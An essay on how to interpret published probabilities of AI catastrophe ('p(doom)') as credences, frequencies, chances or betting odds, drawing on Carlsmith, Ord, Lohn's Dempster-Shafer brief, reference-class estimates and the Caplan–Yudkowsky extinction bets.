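Some of the best-known AI risk estimates were explicitly presented as degrees of belief. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith assigns "rough subjective credences" to his premises and calls his 5% total a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate". He says his main aim is to lay out the arguments so that people can debate them. But he thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism", and that their actions will often express bets about the future even if they make no forecasts.

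In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives his best estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years as one in six overall, including one in ten from AI. Walker, discussing the one in six with the physicist David Deutsch in *Against Bayesianism*, notes that Ord claims only the right order of magnitude. Ord could not have reached the AI figure by counting past cases. In a passage that the machine learning researcher Vaden Masrani quotes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Ord says he starts from the overall view of experts, who give about a one in two chance that AI outperforms humans at almost every task this century. He then applies his own judgement to what might follow, so his AI figure is a credence based partly on other people's credences.

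### Before and after allowing for other people

A person can report what the arguments alone lead them to believe, or what they believe after considering that other informed people disagree. The second is often called an all-things-considered view. People quote both as p(doom), and the two can differ greatly.

In 2025 Liam Robins, a student at George Washington University, worked through the arguments about AI step by step and arrived at a P(doom) of 38%. He then lowered it to about 3% to allow for the failure of earlier predictions of doom, the optimism of superforecasters and the apparent calm of AI insiders and government officials. He raised it to 8% in the debate *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, after Shapira challenged the idea that the insiders' calm was good evidence.

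Robins' 38% better indicates how convincing he finds the arguments, and his 8% better indicates how worried he is. Anyone learning from several people's estimates needs to know which kind of number each person is giving. If nine people have lowered their estimates because a tenth person they respect gave a low one, all ten low numbers may reflect that one person's judgement.

It can be reasonable to defer to an expert's estimate. Alexander compares quoting the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% with saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Both are evidence that someone who knows the subject found some arguments convincing, though neither is itself an argument. The comparison is weak in one respect. Climatologists largely agree with one another, while AI researchers disagree enough that anyone deferring to them first has to choose which ones.

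### Two people at 10%

Suppose Maya and Tom both put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. Maya has studied the question for ten years. Tom heard about it this morning and chose 10% because it felt about right for something alarming but unlikely.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its **weight**. New evidence can move the probability up or down, but it always adds weight. Maya's 10% has much more weight than Tom's. A credence has the related property of **resilience** if learning more would change it little.

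A probability based on more evidence usually changes less when new evidence arrives. Suppose Maya has drawn 1,000 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and 100 were black. Tom has only a hunch, which he treats as equivalent to ten draws with one black. Both give the next ball a 10% probability of being black. If they then see five black balls in a row, Maya's probability rises to 105/1,005, or 10.4%, and Tom's rises to 6/15, or 40%.

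With AI, a credence can have a lot of weight and little resilience. Suppose that after her ten years Maya thinks the risk of catastrophe depends on whether a pessimistic theory is true. She gives the theory a 10% chance, and thinks catastrophe is 91% likely if it is true and 1% likely if it is false. Her p(doom) is therefore 0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 1%, or 10%. An experiment then gives a result that is five times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Her credence in the theory rises to 36%, and her p(doom) to 33%. A colleague who thinks catastrophe is 10% likely whether or not the theory is true would stay at 10%.

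### Probabilities over probabilities

Maya's 10% is an average of two probabilities, 91% and 1%, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be correct. The average is enough for deciding on a single bet today, but she needs both probabilities and their weights to work out how to respond to new evidence.

Averages like this can surprise the people who hold them. Someone who can't decide whether the risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% might give each guess equal weight. Their middle guess is 0.1%, but their average is 2.2%, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% guess. They could describe the risk as "probably about one in a thousand" or as "2.2%" without changing their mind.

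The inner probabilities might be chances, if AI catastrophe has a chance, or they might be how strongly the evidence supports catastrophe. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses a puzzle for the second reading. Suppose a sealed report contains evidence that is either strongly for a claim or strongly against it, and you don't know which. Your credence in the claim might reasonably be 50%, although you are sure that the evidence in the report makes the claim much more or much less likely than that. Lennertz argues that we can still understand credences as thoughts about evidential probability, but the case shows that someone with a middling credence needn't think the evidence is balanced.

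Alexander thinks ordinary forecasts don't need any of this. A fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process with two outcomes randomly labelled heads and tails all get 50% for heads. The 50% describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much the speaker knows can ask. He's right that the 50% isn't flawed for leaving that out. But few readers of a headline can ask, so whoever publishes a p(doom) should say something about the evidence behind it.

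### Ranges instead of numbers

Some philosophers and statisticians think Tom shouldn't have a single number. The theory of **imprecise probabilities** represents his belief as a set of probabilities, such as everything from 1% to 40%. This differs from a probability over probabilities because Tom gives no weights to the numbers in the range, so the range has no average and he doesn't have to treat 12% as likelier than 13%.

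When evidence arrives, Tom updates every probability in his set by Bayes' theorem. This works well if the set is fairly narrow. If he tries to express complete ignorance by including every probability strictly between 0 and 1, he can never learn anything, because multiplying all possible odds by ten gives all possible odds again. So he has to start with some opinion, and someone who objects to his prior can object to the ends of his range for the same reason.

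*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a different pair of numbers, **belief** and **plausibility**. They come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. "Belief" here is a technical term for the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

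Lohn illustrates belief and plausibility with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Belief in a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars. If you guess from the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

For AI, an analyst divides one unit of support into three parts. Suppose 0.05 goes to catastrophe and 0.55 to no catastrophe, while 0.40 is uncommitted because the evidence doesn't favour either. Then

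- belief in catastrophe = 0.05
- plausibility of catastrophe = 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

In ordinary probability theory, assigning 0.05 to catastrophe would mean assigning 0.95 to its absence. Here the 0.40 can stay uncommitted. Lohn shows why that might make sense using the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation gives 0.8 support to his guilt, but the other 0.2 isn't evidence of his innocence, since an unreliable witness might still accuse the right man.

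The same division can give more than one probability. Lohn's formula leaves out the uncommitted part and gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.55), or about 8.3%, while splitting the uncommitted 0.40 equally between the two outcomes gives 25%. The division also can't be recovered from the probability. Lohn's formula gives 25% for a division of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, where the expert thinks the evidence is complete, and for one of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, where the expert has almost no evidence.

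This means that probabilities alone don't show where two groups disagree. Lohn discusses a study in which a sceptical group put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have a belief of just 0.0005 if the sceptics saw strong evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group saw almost none either way. Lohn thinks their beliefs probably did differ, because the concerned group was impressed by cases in which more intelligent species drove others extinct, and the sceptics by how slowly big changes usually happen.

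Lohn acknowledges that an expert who assigns 0.05 of support is still guessing, which is the method's weak point. The 1/6 for a die comes from counting its sides, and AI has nothing similar to count. He also thinks these guesses might be less accurate than probability estimates, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Combining experts who conflict can also mean that belief and plausibility are no longer lower and upper bounds on a probability. His simplest suggestion is to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and against it, which is useful even without the arithmetic.

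### How to decide with a range

Suppose a precaution costs 20 and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. The precaution is worth paying for if the probability of catastrophe is above 20%, so someone who puts it at 10% should decline and someone who puts it at 30% should pay. Someone whose range runs from 5% to 45% needs another rule, because that range includes values on both sides of 20%.

They could prepare for the worst and treat the probability as 45%. They would then pay for protection, but they would also do so against almost any danger they knew nothing about, because total ignorance gives every danger a plausibility of 1. They could act only if acting is the better choice at every probability in the range, which makes doing nothing the default. Or they could pick a number within the range. They would pay at the midpoint of 25% but not at the 8.3% from Lohn's formula, so the decision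 depends on which formula they choose.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that ranges can also lead people to give up free money. For example, someone who gives an event a probability of 5% to 45% might be offered two bets on it. The first pays 8 if the event happens and loses 2 if it doesn't. The second loses 7 if it happens and pays 3 if it doesn't. The first bet has an expected loss of 1.5 at 5%, and the second has the same expected loss at 45%. A person who accepts only bets with an expected gain at every probability in the range will therefore turn down both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 1. Defenders of ranges can reply that people should judge the bets as a package. That works when the bets are offered together, but it is harder to apply to decisions spread over years.

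These objections show that a range alone isn't enough to decide what to do, but not that the evidence supports a sharp number better. Sometimes neither is needed. In the comments on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, one reader imagines telling a decision maker that a bill would halve a risk. The decision maker may want the risk halved whether it starts at 27% or 5%, though the starting figure matters if the bill is expensive.

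### The Popperian objection

Some critics reject both sharp numbers and ranges. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people advance knowledge by proposing and criticising explanations, not by raising the probability of theories.

Deutsch, a Popperian, argues that the future of civilisation depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, and that nobody can predict such knowledge without already having it. He told Walker that no one in 1900 could have included nuclear power in a forecast of energy production. Even someone who had somehow known about it might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, without knowing that an environmental movement would turn people against it. Deutsch calls forecasts of this kind prophecy, and says we should "absolutely not" use figures like Ord's one in six to set priorities. But he accepts probabilities for impacts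 from the asteroid belt, because good explanations support them.

People can have reasonable opinions about the effects of a future discovery, even though Deutsch is right that nobody can state its content in advance. A chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's every move without being as good as the grandmaster, but can still be confident of losing. The effects of AI are harder to predict, since chess has fixed rules and a long record of beginners losing. Deutsch's argument is therefore a good reason to keep credences about AI modest and fragile, but a poor reason to have none.

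Deutsch himself leaves some room for credences. When Walker asked about a passage in one of Deutsch's books on humans achieving immortality within a few lifetimes, Deutsch said that it would be a mistake as a prediction but accurate as a description of what he personally conjectures. A credence also describes what someone personally thinks, using a number.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the related objection that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI, so there is nothing definite to assign probabilities to. But either AI causes a catastrophe by some route or it doesn't, and those two possibilities cover even the routes nobody has imagined. De Canson argues in *Beliefs about unobserved* that when people think of a new possibility, they divide up possibilities they already had. A forecaster in 1900 could have given some credence to "a source of energy not yet known" and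 later split it to make room for nuclear power. Forecasters can therefore assign a probability to an AI catastrophe by any route, though this doesn't tell them how much of it to assign to unknown routes.

Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast *Increments*, object mainly to the numbers. In *Is P(doom) meaningful?*, Chugg declined to give a p(doom) because it would vary wildly from day to day and he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Masrani put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture. He would say how strongly he believes things, even on a ten-point scale, but he wouldn't call the answers probabilities. He objects that people then compare a one-in-ten guess for superintelligence with a one-in-a-million figure for volcanoes that rests on geological records. The notes to their episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* make clear that they aren't defending the view that all probabilities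 are frequencies.

Chugg imagines two analysts who put the risk of nuclear war at 1 in 10 and 1 in 50. They start arguing about weapons and incentives, and he sees no use in attaching a new number at the end. The number is of little use to the analysts, who have heard the arguments, but it is useful to someone who hasn't. In Alexander's example, experts think a Mars landing by 2050 is unlikely. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and space agencies might act differently on the two.

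Masrani also imagines answering Ord by saying that he is an expert too and puts the chance of AI outperforming humans this century at 0.00001%. Anyone can make up a number and defend it like this, he says, so nobody learns anything. This objection works against people who offer a p(doom) in place of an argument. It doesn't show that a p(doom) is meaningless, because "I believe it" is also a bad argument but still has a meaning.

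The two sides differ most over how people make decisions. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, a correspondent of Masrani's argues that our credences already influence whether we pack an umbrella, so the best we can do is improve them. Masrani replies that people decide by inventing options and criticising them. When a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested going part-time or taking leave instead of weighing quitting against staying. That is good advice, and assigning probabilities doesn't produce new options. But once several options remain after criticism, the friend still has to judge which is most likely to work.

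Alexander's strongest argument for the numbers is that some people have proved good at producing them. When Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives 17% to events such as an impeachment, about 17% of them happen, and a trader who used those numbers would do better than one who guessed. He says critics who won't call such a number a probability can call it a "shmrobability", but should treat it exactly as they would a probability. His own shmrobability of AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%.

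The argument works for impeachments, and it shows that a credence about an event that never repeats can carry information. But Alexander's 20% does not have the same support, because no set of past AI catastrophes shows that he or anyone else is good at predicting them. The Cosmos Institute essay objects that people treat such figures as rough heuristics when challenged and as serious inputs when calculating expected values. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about impeachments or the weather. Masrani is right that a one in ten for AI and a one in a million for volcanoes rest on very different evidence, but a government with one budget for both still has to compare them.

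## Reading the numbers as frequencies or chances

A p(doom) could be based on records, like the figure for volcanoes, only if AI belonged to a group of cases, some of which had ended in catastrophe. A p(doom) of 10% would then mean that about a tenth of those cases had ended in catastrophe.

We have no record of civilisations building superintelligence, so any frequency must come from a group of other cases. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several such groups in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*.

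### Trying the candidates

The most direct comparison would be with past human extinctions, but there have been none. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the yearly risk could have been, given that our species has survived for 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving this long, so the risk was almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the risk was probably lower than that too. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.06% over fifty years.

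This bound covers only natural dangers, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar bound holds for dangers our ancestors never faced. Survivorship is another worry. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom 2005) argues that observers can only find themselves in places that escaped destruction, so they can't conclude from their own survival that destruction is rare. In the simplest model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried, this effect changes the bound by less than a factor of two. If extinction had been very likely, the few species that survived long enough to do science would mostly have reached that point quickly, and would look back on a short history.

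New technologies are a more natural group for AI. Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of inventions for those that someone at the time might have feared would end humanity. None did. A raw frequency of 0 out of n would make the risk from AI exactly zero, so he started from a standard statistical prior, under which n harmless cases give an estimate of 1/(2n + 2). Nine harmless cases give 5% and 81 give 0.6%, which are roughly his fifty-year results for broad categories of invention and for individual inventions, respectively. Laplace's older rule, 1/(n + 2), would give 9% for the nine categories. Because the data contain no extinctions, the estimate depends on the prior and on how finely one divides up the history of technology.

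Estimates based on species displaced by more capable ones are much higher. About 67% of the genera of very large animals died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of four living genera of great apes, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that followed the arrival of the other three, so the average for a great ape genus is 17%. The same extinctions give an average of 0.9% across all 72 primate genera.

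Sceptics often group AI with past predictions of doom, as Robins did when he lowered his 38%. Every prediction that humanity was about to die out has failed so far, but anyone counting them would find that, because nobody would be left to count a correct one. Freitas-Groff uses a more informative group, the suggested causes of extinction for which someone has made an estimate with some basis in data. It includes asteroids, supernovae, nuclear war and biological weapons.

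| Reference class | Range over fifty years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival so far | probably below 0.06% | none given |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species displaced by more capable ones | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Some rows also need further assumptions. For example, Freitas-Groff has to assume that AI might act far faster than humans did, to fit tens of thousands of years of human expansion into fifty years.

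Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI extinction has no reference class, because none of these groups bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that this is a matter of degree. The choice of data might change a driver's estimated accident risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Freitas-Groff had already considered the complaint that the method ends in "reference-class tennis", with each side choosing the class that suits it. He thinks the method still shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a good reason to use it, but none of the results is a frequency of AI catastrophes.

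### Hájek's problem

Suppose John Smith is a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, before antibiotics, and we want the probability that he will live to 61. He belongs both to the group of fifty-year-old Englishmen, most of whom live to 61, and to the group of people with tuberculosis, most of whom don't. If we keep narrowing the group until it fits him exactly, it contains only John Smith, and the frequency will be 0 or 1. This is the **reference class problem**, in which the probability of an event changes with how we classify the event, and nothing about the event determines which classification is right.

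The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem, usually seen as one for those who define probability as frequency, has versions that affect other accounts. The classical account divides the possibilities into equally likely ones, so the answer depends on how one divides them. A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so someone has to decide which features of the situation belong to the set-up. A subjectivist who wants degrees of belief to follow known frequencies still has to say which frequencies. A subjectivist who asks only that degrees of belief be coherent avoids the problem, but Hájek objects that it is then unclear why such probabilities should guide anyone's decisions.

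Hájek's own proposal is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith has a probability of reaching 61 given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman, and another given that he also has tuberculosis, but neither is his one true probability. Hájek concedes that an insurer still wouldn't know which one to use. Similarly, the extinction rate among animals that met humans and the rate at which frightening inventions have caused extinction could both be accurate, and we still wouldn't know what to expect from AI.

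Someone who calls a p(doom) a credence still has to choose a reference class. Devanesan (2023) makes this point about medicine in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, replying to a proposal that doctors treat a patient's probability as a credence. The doctor still has to decide which facts should shape it. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but concedes that these tools can't solve it for a single case.

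### Counting futures

People sometimes express a p(doom) as a share of possible futures, for example by saying that AI kills everyone in one future out of ten. Weather forecasters actually count simulated futures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its model about fifty times, changing the starting conditions slightly each time because nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly. If it rains in Oslo in five of the fifty runs, the raw probability of rain is 10%.

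The forecasters then check that number by counting how often it rained on the days when a tenth of the runs produced rain. Without this check, the 10% would describe only the model's runs. The runs are often too similar to one another, which makes the raw percentages overconfident, so forecasters correct for this.

A computer can also generate thousands of AI futures. For instance, it can take a chain of premises like Carlsmith's, draw a probability for each from a range of people's estimates, multiply them, and repeat. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates works with uncertainty about such conditional probabilities and reaches a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He adds that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This kind of calculation is useful for working out what a set of opinions implies. But other people's opinions would produce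 a different share of bad futures, and there are no past outcomes to correct the result with.

### Is there a chance of doom?

Bates writes of a world where the risk is below 3%. "The risk" here sounds like a chance, a property of that world that people in it could be wrong about.

On one view, the complete state of the world at a given moment and the laws of nature together fix the chance of everything that happens later. If those laws are deterministic, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0 or 1, and a forecaster who gives 10% is 10% confident that it is already bound to happen. Otherwise, the chance may lie between 0 and 1, and a treaty or a reckless product launch could change it within a week.

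Physicists can learn an atom's chance of decaying by observing billions of atoms of the same kind, and engineers can sometimes calculate a new machine's chance of failing from the known failure rates of its parts. Neither method works for AI catastrophe, because we have only one world to observe and no theory that predicts the outcome from its present state. So if catastrophe has an objective chance, nobody can currently know what it is.

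The philosopher David Lewis proposed that anyone who knows the chance of an event should adopt it as their credence. Someone who is unsure of the chance should average the values they consider possible, so a forecaster trying to estimate the chance still reports a credence. If one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and another at 20%, at least one of them is mistaken, but the outcome wouldn't show which, because the catastrophe could happen or not happen at either chance.

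### The frequency that forecasters do have

Calibration does involve a real frequency, such as the share of events that happened among those a forecaster gave a 10% chance. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that when we group predictions by their stated probability, the condition for calibration is the same as the definition of probability in finite frequentism, the view that a probability is a share of a finite group. But this group is odd, because it may include elections, wars and share prices whose only link is that one person gave them the same probability.

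Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities to the same event, so calibration can't be a property of the event itself. Suppose it rains on 40% of September days in Oslo. A forecaster who says 40% every day is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster studies the pressure charts and says 10% on half the days and 70% on the other half. If it rains at those rates, she is perfectly calibrated too, even though on a given Tuesday the first may say 40% and the second 10%.

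In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' figure is a credence, or degree of belief, not the share of some set of cases that end in extinction. Their record on short-range questions supports it only to the extent that their skill on those questions carries over to this one.

### From small harms to large ones

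Frequencies can describe AI harms that are small enough to happen often. Grey and Segerie report that the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can count the cases for each year. Governments can add up annual losses from cybercrime, and developers can measure how often a model fails a test.

A rising count of AI incidents may only mean that more people use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, therefore plots incidents against usage. It also warns that loss records go out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, an insurance claim from three years ago involves agents that could only complete tasks about 1/500 as long. The worst cases have also changed, from a chatbot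 inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from records like these requires extrapolation. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls with their size. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal extrapolates from records of terrorism, which are far better than those for AI. Deaths in more than 13,000 attacks follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending this trend to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. But titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the trend holds over about three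 orders of magnitude and would have to hold for another seven, and a slight downward bend could make the probability a thousand times smaller.

The data apparently come from Clauset and Woodard's *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), and their figures make the problem look worse. They estimate the power law's exponent at 2.4, give or take 0.1. When extrapolating from ten deaths to eight billion, the difference between 2.3 and 2.5 changes the estimate 60-fold. titotal notes that the exponent ranged from 1.5 to 3 over the period, which changes the estimate by a factor of about 20 trillion. Clauset and Woodard also couldn't rule out two other curves for the largest attacks.

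In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extrapolated from biological and chemical terrorism alone, using a method they call naive. In their data, attacks that kill ten times as many people are only about a third as common. They assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks killing over five billion people would lead to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year, or about 1 in 14,000 over fifty years. That is more than 20,000 times titotal's figure for terrorism of every kind, although the risk from all terrorism can't be lower than the risk from these two kinds.

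Extrapolation works better when the event being forecast is closer in size to those in the data. Clauset and Woodard removed the attacks of 11 September 2001 from their data, fitted the rest, and estimated an 11–35% probability of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007. The 11 September attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest, so the smaller attacks contained information about an event well outside their range. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard suggest that much less severe events may yield accurate probabilities for large ones. Extinction, however, would be more than two million times as deadly as 11 September. titotal's argument is convincing for an extrapolation that large, but it gives little reason to ignore incident data when forecasting events like LEAP's smaller one, which has a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

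titotal expects that AI has killed too few people to establish a trend, and that any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. Freitas-Groff had in fact tried this. He found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems killed people, called any fit tenuous, and got an average of 0.07% for AI killing eight billion people within fifty years. So titotal is right about the data, but the answer need not come out very low. This one is about 240,000 times the figure for terrorism, and with so few deaths to fit, it deserves no more trust.

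All of these calculations assume that the same process produces small and large harms, but an invented refund policy and an AI takeover may have very little in common. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models systems that jump suddenly when some quantity crosses a threshold. In such a system, the harm before the jump would be a poor guide to the harm after it. *Dark Speculation* points out that even the simplest formula for AI losses needs someone to specify how large the losses tend to be once something has gone wrong.

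An analyst can estimate an unfamiliar AI risk partly from the records of a familiar one. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse that replaces its ordinary picking robots with AI-driven ones. The analyst starts with the old robots' failure records and adds a small probability, ε, that a failure is of a new and extreme kind. Experts can choose ε by judgement and revise it as records of the new robots accumulate. If the old robots practically never caused a disaster, the probability that a failure is disastrous is ε times the share of extreme failures that are disastrous. That probability is therefore the experts' credence at first, even though the numbers for everyday breakdowns come from the old robots' records.

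## Reading the numbers as betting odds

People who doubt a stated probability often challenge the speaker to bet on it. De Finetti used bets to define probability. On his account, your probability for an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens.

### The Dutch book

The woman in Oslo who gives rain 10% should be ready to buy or sell, for 10 kroner, a ticket that pays 100 kroner if it rains. If she also gives a dry day 95%, a bookmaker can sell her the rain ticket for 10 kroner and a dry-day ticket for 95. She pays 105 kroner, exactly one ticket pays 100, and she loses 5 kroner whatever the weather. If she gave a dry day only 85%, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 95 kroner, and she would have to pay out 100.

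Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a **Dutch book**. If a forecaster's probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%, a bookmaker can't use them to make a Dutch book against her. The Dutch book argument for coherence is that a bookmaker can make one against anyone who breaks this or any other rule of probability.

The argument works only if she will trade at her stated prices and a krone is as useful to her whether it rains or not. The second assumption is harmless for small bets on the weather, but it fails for bets on extinction.

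### A ticket nobody can cash

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI kills everyone by the end of 2036. Someone who puts the chance of that at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% should both pay nothing for the ticket, because neither could spend the winnings. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives is worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed $100 on that date, because it pays in every future where they could spend the money. If betting prices define probabilities, both people therefore have a p(doom) of 0% and give survival 100%. These prices are coherent, so no bookmaker can exploit them, but nobody could learn from them what either person believes about the risk.

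The price of a ticket depends on how likely the buyer thinks the event is and how useful money would be if it happened. People pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss because money is unusually useful after a fire. Economists use the term **risk-neutral probability** for the probability you get from a price if you assume money is equally useful in every outcome.

The risk-neutral probability of an outcome is the credence in it multiplied by the usefulness of an extra dollar in that outcome, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. If a recession has a 10% probability and would make an extra dollar twice as useful, its risk-neutral probability is (0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 18%. An extra dollar has no use after extinction, so the risk-neutral probability of extinction is zero for any credence below 100%.

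Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that a payout would also be worth nothing if AI gave everyone as much as they could want. In a disaster that most people survive, however, money from a safe investment might be worth more than usual. A ticket on LEAP's global catastrophe could therefore sell for more than its buyers' credence would justify, if they expected someone to be around to pay out.

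Bets on AI work better when the winner can collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made in August 2026 on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on yes, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. The break-even probability is therefore 20% (60/300). But explosive growth would probably make the bettors richer in other ways, so the money at stake would matter less to them. If a dollar became half as useful to them, the break-even probability would rise to about 33%, and Moll could reasonably take his side of the bet while believing that explosive growth had a 30% chance.

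### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

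A ten-year version shows how much such a bet can reveal. A sceptic pays a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist repays X if the world survives. Suppose that both of them, if they were certain to survive, would value $100 now as highly as $148.02 in ten years, which is what $100 grows to at 4% interest. If the probability of doom is p, the break-even repayment satisfies

(1 − p) × X = 148.02.

A pessimist who puts the probability that the world ends at 10% breaks even by repaying about $164.50, while a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% needs to be repaid about $148.20. They can bet because both expect to gain from any repayment between those amounts. The amounts correspond to annual interest rates of 5.1% and 4.0%, so a hundredfold disagreement about the probability changes the rate by about one percentage point.

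Ordinary doubts about repayment can outweigh that. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimist won't pay even if the world survives, the sceptic needs a promised repayment of about $164.60, which is slightly more than the pessimist will offer, so there is no deal. Readers of Caplan's post raised this worry, and one thought the most likely problem was that the parties would forget the bet or not bother to settle it by 2030.

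Another reader, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The objection is serious, because a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 4% has no reason to promise the sceptic 5%. The sceptic could lend to someone else instead, perhaps the government, but that loan would also pay nothing after extinction. If both can borrow and lend freely at 4%, that rate sets the terms of the bet whatever they believe about AI. Caplan saw the wager mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 invested elsewhere would double in 13 years.

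The actual terms don't give Yudkowsky's probability either. If he discounted future money at 4% a year, he would expect to gain from the bet only if he put the probability of doom before 2030 above about 17%. At 1% a year, he would have to put it above 43%. He also commented that he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival because he had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars while Caplan kept winning. He said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part.

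*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second wager on the same terms. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn, who also expects AI to cause human extinction, $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. Doubling money in under four years is a return of more than 18% a year, so this bet is harder to mistake for an ordinary loan. At a 4% discount rate, Colbourn can expect to gain only if he thinks extinction before 2030 is more than about 40% likely. Taking the bet is some evidence that he is sincere, though the stake is small and he may value the publicity.

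Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they "obviously" would if they took their view seriously. This argument has some force against people who are nearly certain of doom within a few years, but much less against someone at 10%, who would gain about one percentage point of interest and have a 90% chance of living with the debts. Lenders also limit how much people can borrow. One participant in a discussion of a similar bet could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. People who hope to prevent a catastrophe may also want to keep their savings for the futures in which they succeed.

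### Markets on the end of the world

Prediction markets let many people trade tickets of this kind, and observers read the price as a probability. People on Manifold trade mostly with play money. In mid-2026, Accrue listed a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders.

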